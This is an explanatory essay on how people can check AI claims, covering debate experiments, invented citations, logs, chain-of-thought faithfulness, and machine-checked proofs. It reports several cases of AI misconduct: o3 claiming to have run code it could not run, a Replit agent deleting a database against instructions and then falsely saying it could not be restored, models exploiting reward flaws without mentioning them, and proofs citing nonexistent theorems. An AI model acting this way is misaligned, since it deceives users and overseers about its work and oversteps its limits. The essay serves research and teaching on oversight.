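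*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) first tested debate with people in every role. The judge chose between a right and a wrong answer to a hard question about a science-fiction story that she couldn't read. The debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, had the full story. Each could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations, which the software highlighted to show the judge they were really in the story. A consultant had twice the space and argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

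In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar questions but had GPT-4 Turbo write the arguments. It wrote 16 versions of each, and a model picked the most persuasive. A tool marked a quotation as verified only if it exactly matched text in the story.

| Who argued | Who judged | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate |
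|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate had no advantage in the second row, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges chose the wrong answer 13% of the time when GPT-4 argued for it as a consultant, compared with 40% when a human consultant did. An opponent is therefore most useful when the first speaker is good at misleading people.

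### What the quotations contribute

A verified quotation is independent evidence of what the story says, because the software confirms only sentences that are in it. But the debater chooses which sentences to show and, like Milgrom's salesman, can hide facts but can't misreport them. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage, while in consultancy nobody else can reveal it. Khan and colleagues reviewed every wrong human verdict and found that in 74% of those from consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

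They also tested how much of the benefit came from the quotations. AI judges saw only quotations, only arguments, or both. In both debate and consultancy, the judges were most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. The researchers didn't repeat this test with people, but 81% of the human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

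More quotations don't necessarily help. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and human debaters only 3.5%, yet judges did better with the debaters. One likely reason is that two people with opposite aims chose the debaters' quotations. Another, the researchers suggest, is that a judge can trust a claim more when a well-informed opponent has tried and failed to refute it.

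Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only where debaters can provide verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with simpler options on nine tasks, using only AI judges. When the answer was in an article the judge couldn't see, debate helped all but the weakest judge, but every judge did best when it read the article itself. On mathematics, logic and knowledge questions with no hidden article, debate helped little or not at all compared with letting the judge answer alone. So a reader who can open the source should usually read it before asking two AIs to argue about it.

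Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also tested what happens when the AI defends the answer it considers right, as it does in everyday use. An opponent made judges much more likely to notice when the AI had chosen a wrong answer, but slightly less accurate when it had chosen the right one.

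### Debates about real facts

Two newer studies asked human judges real-world questions on which they already had opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes an experiment on COVID-19 claims with judges who held mainstream or sceptical views. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy also made judges with mainstream views more confident in answers that were still wrong.

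In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on ten little-known developments in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and consultancy changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but its advantage over consultancy is less certain. The debate group started about ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. It finished about nine points ahead, but judging from the percentages, the groups had roughly 90 and 80 people, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

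The contrast with the 84% and 88% in the story experiments fits Khan and colleagues' warning about verified evidence, although the tasks also differ in other ways. In the example of supersonic aircraft, the true account of an accident in 2000 was that a commercial flight had crashed, and the false one was that it was a test flight that showed such aircraft couldn't work. A judge who can't look up the accident has to pick whichever of the two confident accounts sounds better.

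The judges' more confident answers deserved more trust. Judges who had read a debate on the question and were at least 75% confident afterwards were right 74% of the time. When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' answers, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy reached 65.3%.

### Is a lie harder to defend than to refute?

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Michael and colleagues explain that the proposal depends on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. An AI that learns to win debates would then learn to tell the truth, because an equally able opponent would expose its lies. If the premise is false, the training would make the AI better at lying.

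The results from Khan and colleagues support the premise. Their AI debaters won more often when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive. AI judges therefore became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Choosing the most persuasive of several answers is a mild form of the selection in preference training, so an opponent may be able to reverse some of the harm from that selection. Kenton and colleagues also found that every debater they tested had an advantage when arguing for the right answer, but this advantage didn't clearly grow with the debaters' skill.

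The advantage may partly come from preference training, which had already made these models better at defending true answers. Khan and colleagues noticed that debaters with the wrong answer often conceded, and changed the instructions to reduce this. But a model trained purely to win might be much better at defending false answers.

Carro and colleagues report a contrary result from panels of three AI judges that read a debate and then discussed it. The researchers had instructed some judges to start with a true view of the topic and others with a false one. When all three judges were copies of the same model, outvoted judges gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and corrected a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, outvoted judges gave up a right answer 18.7% of the time and corrected a wrong one 25.8% of the time. This is only indirect evidence about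 debate, because judges who are trying to agree have less reason to attack a false argument than debaters who are trying to win.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The premise also depends on the opponent being able to find the lie. In an *obfuscated argument*, a flaw exists but neither side can find it with reasonable effort.

Suppose an AI claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. Neither the AI nor its opponent knows these primes. A number that isn't prime has a divisor between 2 and its square root, so the AI splits those numbers into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false.

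The opponent can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that a number isn't prime without finding its divisors. The result shows that one of the statements is wrong, but to find out which, the opponent would have to make progress on factorising the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If it challenges a range at random, it will be wrong 999 times out of 1,000.

Here the opponent can still win by showing the judge the test result, which checks the claim directly. Many claims can't be checked this way, so the opponent can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest opponent could also say about a sound argument. The story experiments hardly test this problem, because a few quotations are usually enough to expose a wrong answer.

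*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which also contrasts testing a number with factorising it, has the opponent estimate how likely each step is to be true instead of finding the false one. In the example, the opponent could give each of the 1,000 statements a 99.9% probability. That implies one expected mistake in total, so it can still reject the conclusion. The first AI would have to show that one of these estimates is wrong, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the divisor is either. It could split one range into 1,000 smaller ones and hide the flaw again, but the opponent's estimates would then be off by at most one in a million.

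This reply works only if the flaw is hidden from both sides. It is also a mathematical result about idealised debaters, so it doesn't show that real models can estimate such probabilities well.

### When an opponent adds something

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studthe question of when an opponent helps a judge that can already see the whole problem. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and another copy of the same model, acting as a critic, decided whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

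In three of the five pairings of models, adding the critic cut the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected correct solutions. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic made no difference. It was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own after the critic had responded. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

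They also found that rebuttals added no measurable benefit. A single critique provided most of the benefit of a full debate and cost less. Further rounds may matter more when the judge is weaker. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a test in which researchers switched off an AI judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its response to under 50 words. This judge became more reliable when the first AI could reply to its critic, whereas an unrestricted judge gained nothing from the reply in preliminary tests. But in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and his co-authors added mathematics problems and concluded that debate helps only judges above a certain level of ability.

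A critic adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the AI it is checking. If both treat every fourth year as a leap year, the critic will approve a calendar program that wrongly counts 1900 as one. A different model might apply the exception for century years and catch the error, and the same model might catch it if it can consult a calendar.

Debate rules can force the second AI to disagree, but they don't remove the blind spot, because the AI may attack the program's layout and never mention 1900. An opponent that must always object will also object to correct programs as often as to wrong ones, so its objections are no evidence of a fault. When a critic is free to agree, its disagreement is some evidence of a fault, though Elasky and colleagues note that critics in earlier studies sometimes invented problems. The verifier can deal with both difficulties by asking for objections she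 can test. If a critic writes that the program gives the wrong number of days for February 1900, she can run it for that month and compare the answer with a printed calendar.

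## Cited sources and logs of what the AI did

An AI that answers questions can cite a source for its claim, just as a critic can point the verifier to a printed calendar. The citation becomes evidence only when the verifier reads the source.

Suppose a chatbot claims that magnesium tablets prevent leg cramps and cites a clinical trial. The reader then has four things to find out:

1. whether the trial exists
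2. whether it found that magnesium prevented cramps
3. whether it is reliable, which depends on its size, its methods and who ran it
4. whether it is representative of what else is known, since nine other trials may have found no benefit

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, argues that citations, as usually displayed, often show only whether a source exists, and sometimes don't show even that.

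### Invented sources

The newest models invent far fewer sources than ChatGPT did when Schwartz used it. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) sent the same prompts to recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These rarely invented references, though some models still do. Their analysis is a blog post that has not been peer reviewed, as UA.News points out in *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*.

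Progress also depends on the company, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of 69,557 citations from ten commercial models. The models gave no formal citations in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't ask for them, so all the invented references came from prompts that did.

The same audit found that agreement between models is a good filter for invented references. When three or more models gave the same citation, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6%. Two models that each make up a title will seldom make up the same one. Models often share wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, but those questions offer only a few wrong answers to choose from.

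Invented references have become more common in published science. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026), a Polish news report, describes a study led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. The team's software checked 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers by comparing each cited title with the publication listed under the reference's identifier number. The share of papers with a suspect reference rose from about one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in early 2026. Two experts examined 400 of the suspect references and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious.

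The rate is higher in medicine and the life sciences. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports on another Columbia study, which found fabricated references in one of every 277 papers in the PubMed database in the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Topaz thinks this is probably because more researchers use language models, including older ones.

Human authors garble references too, so a reference that matches nothing isn't necessarily an AI's invention. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) therefore measures how many references matched nothing before language models came into use and counts only the excess since then. From 111 million references, it estimates 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. This method can't identify which of the unmatched references were hallucinated.

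Courts have had the same trouble since *Mata*. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, had identified 2,334 cases involving hallucinated material by 23 November 2026. His *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, so inventions that nobody noticed are missing. Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

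The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he largely credits better models and tools. Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more cases. If his quarterly figures go by decision date, 944 of the cases now in his database are from before 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the whole database at 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, so he must have found over 200 of the older ones after that.

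### Real sources that don't support the claim

Looking up a citation in a database catches an invented source, but it rarely catches a real source that is misdescribed or misquoted. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that LawDistrict, a company that sells legal forms, analyzed 3,609 AI errors in court documents. Invented cases made up 53% of the errors. Another 26% misdescribed real cases, and 20% were quotations that do not appear in the opinion. Checking only that the case existed would therefore have missed nearly half of the errors.

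Connecting an AI to a database has the same weakness. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools that search real case law before answering, and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. Their definition of a hallucination includes citing a real ruling for something it doesn't establish.

*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a program that splits a medical answer into separate statements, downloads the cited pages and has a language model judge whether the pages support each statement. The researchers ran it on seven models, 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. GPT-4o with web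 search did best, but about 30% of its statements lacked support. These figures measure how often the cited sources fail to support what the AI wrote, not how often the medical claims are wrong, since an unsupported statement can be true.

Journalists found similar faults in AI answers about news, in a study published by the BBC and the EBU (2025), the association of European public broadcasters. They assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In 31% of the answers the sourcing had serious problems, meaning that attributions were missing, misleading or wrong, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while every other assistant had them in fewer than 25%, according to the full report by the EBU and BBC. On questions about BBC news, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell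 from 51% to 37% within the year, according to ASIS International. No equally broad study covers the models of late 2026.

It is harder to measure how often AIs cite sources that are real and relevant but unreliable. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests chatbots on false claims circulating online. In August 2025 it found that ten leading chatbots repeated the false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. It attributed the rise partly to web search, with which the chatbots declined fewer questions and sometimes drew on propaganda sites. But NewsGuard writes some of its prompts to elicit the false claims, so ordinary users should encounter them less often.

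Checking whether a source is representative is harder still, because the person grading the answer has to know what the AI left out. Lawyers can partly solve this with a *citator*, an index that lists what later courts did with a ruling and can show that a genuine case has been overturned. The established citators require a subscription, but Hicks describes a free one under construction. Most fields have nothing so systematic, so a reader checking the magnesium claim would have to look for a review of all the trials herself.

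### What readers do with citations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations make people trust an answer even when the citations are irrelevant. In March 2024, 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Of those shown citations, some got pages that a Google search had found for that answer, and the rest got pages taken from other participants' questions.

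The researchers report that people trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. A random citation is equally likely to appear whether the answer is right or wrong (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it should not have raised trust. The relevant citations were only somewhat better evidence, because they were found by a search after ChatGPT had written its answer and nobody confirmed that the pages agreed with it.

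Participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over it. They did this for 193 of 1,976 answers (just under 10%), and 83 of the 197 people who had citations did it at least once. Those who checked trusted the answer less. Ding and colleagues take this as support for the idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them, so people check when they have doubts. Checking could also have lowered trust, if people saw an address unrelated to their question. Answers whose random citations had been checked scored 7.55 on average, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because participants chose when to check.

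Outside experiments, people seem to check even less. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults for a month (*Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the search results*, 2025). They clicked a link in Google's AI summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. Many of those searches probably didn't matter enough to check. But a company that saw how rarely people clicked would have little commercial reason to make its citations accurate.

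Opening the cited page is also not enough if the reader can't judge how reliable it is. Wineburg and McGrew (2019), in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford students evaluate unfamiliar websites. One task compared articles on bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. Both sites look professional. The historians and students mostly read down the page and considered its design, references and tone. The fact-checkers left almost at once and opened new tabs to find out what others had written about each organisation. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, but only half of the historians did, and most of the students preferred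 the College.

The fact-checkers' habit is called *lateral reading*. It works for the same reason that a court's files worked in *Mata*. An organisation controls its own website but has much less control over what others publish about it. A lateral reader would search for the magnesium trial's title with words like "retraction" or "review" before spending an hour on its methods.

Searching can backfire if the results are poor. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which people who searched for information about a false news article became more likely to believe it. The effect was concentrated among people whose search results came from low-quality sites, which often repeat a false story in the same words.

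### Ten Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who left behind more than a thousand open questions. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that tracks them. The site listed all ten problems as "open", which seemed to confirm that nobody had solved them.

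Bloom replied that the post was "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means that he personally doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found such papers. Christian Pommerenke, for instance, had solved problem 1043 in a 1961 paper. Weil deleted the post.

The solutions were real, but the publication dates proved that the claim that they were new was false. Anyone who had opened the papers would have seen the dates, and the mathematicians who ran the searches had described them as literature searches. The label on Bloom's site was weaker evidence than it looked, because one person can easily miss a paper in a century of journals in several languages.

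GPT-5's actual achievement, finding old results, was useful and easy to verify. An expert can spend weeks looking for an old result stated in different terminology, but may need only an afternoon to confirm that a given paper contains it. AI systems have since produced new solutions to some Erdős problems, and mathematicians have to search the literature for earlier solutions before they can call each one new.

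### What an AI claims to have done

Citations concern the outside world, but an AI also makes claims about itself, such as "I ran the code and it works". The best evidence for checking such claims is usually a log, a record that software makes automatically as events happen.

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), a study for the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, found that OpenAI's o3 frequently claimed to have run programs in conversations where it had no tool for running them. In one, it said it had done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, a user asked for a large random prime number, and o3 gave a number that was not prime, although it claimed to have tested it. When challenged, it blamed a copying mistake, then claimed that the original number was lost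 because it had closed the program.

These stories are detailed and consistent, and a reader with only the conversation could easily believe them. But they are false, because the model had no code tool and could not have run any code. A record of its tool use would have been empty.

One of Transluce's possible explanations is that o3 no longer had access to the reasoning behind its earlier answers. The model reasons at length in private before each reply, but the software discards that reasoning before the next turn. If the user then asks how it got a number, the model can only produce a plausible account. "I can't tell" would be accurate, but training may have rewarded that answer less than a confident one.

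When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported two tests in which the model did better than the older o3. In the first, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts and counted how often the models answered anyway. It found that o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In the second, which used a sample of conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, OpenAI judged 4.8% of o3's answers deceptive, compared with 2.1% for GPT-5 when it reasoned first. Outsiders can repeat the first test but not the second, because OpenAI holds both the conversations and the models' private reasoning.

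False claims of this kind do more harm when the AI can act. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, despite his instructions to change nothing. Lemkin wrote on X that the agent then told him the platform could not restore the data, but he tried the restore function anyway and it worked. Anyone could have tested the agent's claim in minutes, but a user who believed it might have given up on the data.

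### What an AI claims to have thought

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called *chain of thought*. The model writes this apparent log itself, whereas separate software records its tool calls. Researchers have therefore tested whether the chain of thought accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions the hints it uses. The researchers gave a model a multiple-choice question, first without a hint and then with one, such as file metadata that contained an answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly caused the switch, and the researchers corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned using the hint in 25%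 of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%.

Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint than when it acknowledged it, so brevity was not a sign of omission. In a second test, the researchers trained models on tasks with a planted flaw that let them earn the reward without doing the work. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

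Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two questions that need opposite answers, such as "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?" The models supported each answer with a plausible argument. GPT-4o-mini did this for 13% of the question pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on did it for only 0.04%.

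All these models are now old, and the tests may make chains of thought look worse than they are in demanding work. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but when a problem is too hard to solve without written steps, those steps have to contain much of the real reasoning. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models had great difficulty hiding what they were doing on such problems. Even so, a chain of thought can be accurate and still omit the factor that mattered. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that earlier work separates accuracy from including that factor, calling the latter *monitorability*, and found that it varies sharply between model families.

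Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can compare its account with the computation itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One process estimated that the sum was around 92. Another, running in parallel, worked out only the last digit, recognising that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing the 5 and carrying the 1.

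Claude probably learned that explanation from texts in which people explain addition, and learned to add by a separate route. The explanation is a false account of what happened inside the model, but it is still a good argument that 36 + 59 = 95, and it is easy to check. The mismatch doesn't matter to a reader who wants only the sum. It matters to a reader who wants to know how a model reached its answer, for example whether a model that recommends rejecting a loan application took the applicant's surname into account.

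The researchers did the tracing on a simplified copy of the model, and got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They partly made up for these limits by suppressing individual components in the real model and checking that its answers changed as they had predicted from the trace.

### Who controls the log

How much a log adds depends on who can write to it and who decides what the reader sees.

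| What the AI claims | Record that bears on it | Who controls the record |
|---|---|---|
| "This ruling exists" | The court's files | The court |
| "I ran this code" | The log of tool calls | The company or person running the AI |
| "All the tests passed" | The test program's output | Whoever runs the tests, and the AI too if it can edit the saved output |
| "This is how I reasoned" | The full chain of thought | The model writes it and the developer decides how much to show |
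| "I carried the 1" | The model's internal activity | The developer, or anyone who can download the model |

An agent that works on someone's computer can often edit the files there. If it keeps its own log of the work, that log is a justification, even if every line has a time stamp. A log that a separate program writes to a place the agent can't reach is independent evidence of which commands ran, but it doesn't show that they were the right commands.

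Users of commercial chatbots mostly have to trust the developer about what they aren't shown. OpenAI, for example, shows ChatGPT users a summary of the model's reasoning but withholds the original. A developer can't easily be wrong about whether a tool ran, but it has a commercial interest in its models appearing to mislead people less often, which is a reason to let outsiders examine a sample of the logs.

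The hint experiment needs no privileged access. A user who suspects that a chatbot endorsed her business plan because she sounded keen on it can open a new conversation, describe the plan as a competitor's and ask again. If the verdict changes, her enthusiasm probably affected it, whatever reasons the chatbot gave the first time. She should try each version several times, because a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

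## Mathematical proofs: human reading and machine checking

A mathematical proof can settle a claim without outside evidence if the reader checks every step. In practice, readers miss gaps, and even experts disagree about whether a short proof is valid.

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock tracked the eye movements of beginning undergraduates and research mathematicians as they judged short proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests they were working out why one line followed from another. But they too disagreed with each other about some of the proofs.

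A year later, in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Alcock and two colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a single argument from undergraduate calculus, and their opinions differed substantially. Those who accepted the argument usually kept their verdict even after seeing an objection other mathematicians had raised. Some of them may have noticed the gap and thought it harmless, because mathematicians differ over how much a proof may leave to the reader.

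In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (Collins and colleagues, 2024), people ranging from undergraduates to professors of mathematics used chatbots for help with undergraduate proofs and rated the answers for correctness and helpfulness. Correct answers were generally rated more helpful, but the two ratings did not always match. None of these experiments measures how often specialists accept a flawed AI proof of a new result. Such a proof is longer than a classroom exercise and has no model solution to compare it with.

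### Experts grading AI proofs

In February 2026 OpenAI misjudged one of its own model's proofs. A group of mathematicians had posted ten problems from their research under the name First Proof. They had solved the problems but not published the solutions, and they gave everyone a week to try. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and released its attempts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) rates five of them as having a high chance of being correct. The company had also thought the attempt at problem 2 was likely correct, but decided it was wrong after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

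OpenAI employs capable mathematicians and also asked outside experts for feedback. But for some problems, its staff picked the best of several attempts. Picking the most convincing attempt favours both correct proofs and wrong ones whose mistakes are hard to see.

The organisers did not grade that first batch. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test with ten new problems. The organisers ran every system themselves, without human help during the run. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems built by academic teams. Those three call publicly available models many times for each problem.

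Thirty specialists then refereed the solutions over two days at Harvard, much as they would for a journal. They didn't know which system had written which solution. Two or three of them read each solution, gave most weight to correctness, and chose one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. A solution with a gap needed only minor revisions if the referee would trust another expert to repair it without checking the repair herself. A correct and comprehensible solution could not fall below that grade, however bad its writing or citations. The editors combined the reports on each solution into a single verdict.

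| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH Zurich and Aarhus | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | about $1,014 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The Zurich and Aarhus system produced nothing for one problem because of a technical fault, and the Princeton team reported faults that had corrupted its run. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system "six or seven" out of ten because some answers were borderline.

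In the editors' summaries, referees disagreed little about whether a solution was correct and more about how serious a gap was. One solution to problem 8 relied on a claim that it wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and they debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. The editors rejected it. On problem 10, all three referees recommended major revisions for ChatGPT's solution, though one considered it close to an outright rejection. On problem 1, one referee found a solution essentially flawless and another wanted clearer wording.

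This record is better than the one in the calculus experiment, but the conditions were also better. The referees were specialists with a shared rule for judging gaps, and they could ask each other mathematical questions, so their verdicts were not fully independent. The test also doesn't show the referees' false positive rate, because their verdicts were the only measure of which solutions were right.

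It does show what wrong AI proofs look like. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems tended to write out the routine parts of an argument in great detail and gloss over the hardest steps. ChatGPT's solution to problem 4 relied on a theorem that it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. Guth's paper contains no such theorem. The supposed theorem was almost the same as the statement to be proved, so the rest of the proof was easy. In problem 5, ChatGPT needed a property to hold at every point, but the result it cited guarantees the property only at *almost* every point, which allows a negligible set of exceptions. ChatGPT presented the solution as complete, and Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble finding the error.

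Several other failed solutions admitted that they were only partial. A reader can believe such an admission, because making it falsely would not help a system pass. Careful detail, even pages of it, is much weaker evidence that a proof is complete. Someone with an hour to check an AI's proof should look for the step that everything else depends on and read any paper the AI cites there.

Reading solutions this carefully takes a lot of work. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading an AI's solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". Her team needed 30 specialists to grade 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each.

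### Certificates

A *certificate* is a justification that a simple mechanical procedure can check, no matter who produced it. In the earlier example, 8,051 = 83 × 97 is a certificate that 8,051 is not prime. The AI wrote the equation, but the result of the multiplication is still independent evidence. If 8,051 were prime, even a very persuasive AI could not find two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,051.

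A certificate supports only the claim that its checking procedure tests. Multiplying 83 by 97 doesn't show that either number is prime, so someone who wanted the complete factorisation would have to check that too. For many claims, nobody knows how to find a short certificate. Mathematicians can often get around this by turning an entire proof into a certificate.

### How Lean checks a proof

A *formal proof* is a proof in a language so precise that a program can check every step. The most popular such language for new mathematics is Lean. Here is a Lean version of the claim about 8,051:

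```
theorem not_prime : ∃ a b : ℕ, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8051 :=
  ⟨83, 97, by norm_num, by norm_num, by norm_num⟩
```

Everything between the first colon and the := sign is the *formal statement*. It means that there are whole numbers a and b, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. The second line is the proof. It supplies the numbers 83 and 97 and then has to justify that 83 is greater than 1, that 97 is greater than 1, and that their product is 8,051. The command norm_num runs a small program that works out each justification.

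Lean converts a written proof into a *proof term*, a single expression that records every logical step. For a research theorem, this term can be enormous. Lean treats a statement as a type, roughly as "whole number" is a type of data, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. A small program called the *kernel* works out the proof term's type and compares it with the statement. If they match, Lean accepts the proof.

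Only the kernel has to be trustworthy. It checks a proof term the same way whether the term came from a mathematician, an AI or a faulty search program. If a bug in norm_num produced a bad justification, the kernel would reject it. Developers keep the kernel small so that others can inspect it, and separate checkers can check the same proof again.

If a proof passes Lean's check, the formal statement follows from the axioms the proof uses, assuming the kernel works correctly. Axioms are statements Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only a few standard ones, but a user can add others, including one that asserts the theorem itself. Lean also has a keyword, `sorry`, that fills a gap in an unfinished proof. A careful verifier therefore has Lean list the axioms behind a theorem, which shows whether its proof depends on added axioms or `sorry`.

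Lean can accept a proof of a formal statement that doesn't mean what its author intended. Suppose someone deletes the two conditions that a and b are greater than 1. The new statement looks similar, and Lean will accept a proof of it, but it is true of every number, because every number equals 1 times itself. The proof would therefore be no evidence that 8,051 isn't prime. In research mathematics, a statement relies on definitions, which rely on other definitions, and a mistake in any of them could have the same effect. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls comparing the formal statement with the intended theorem the crucial part of the work that people still have to do.

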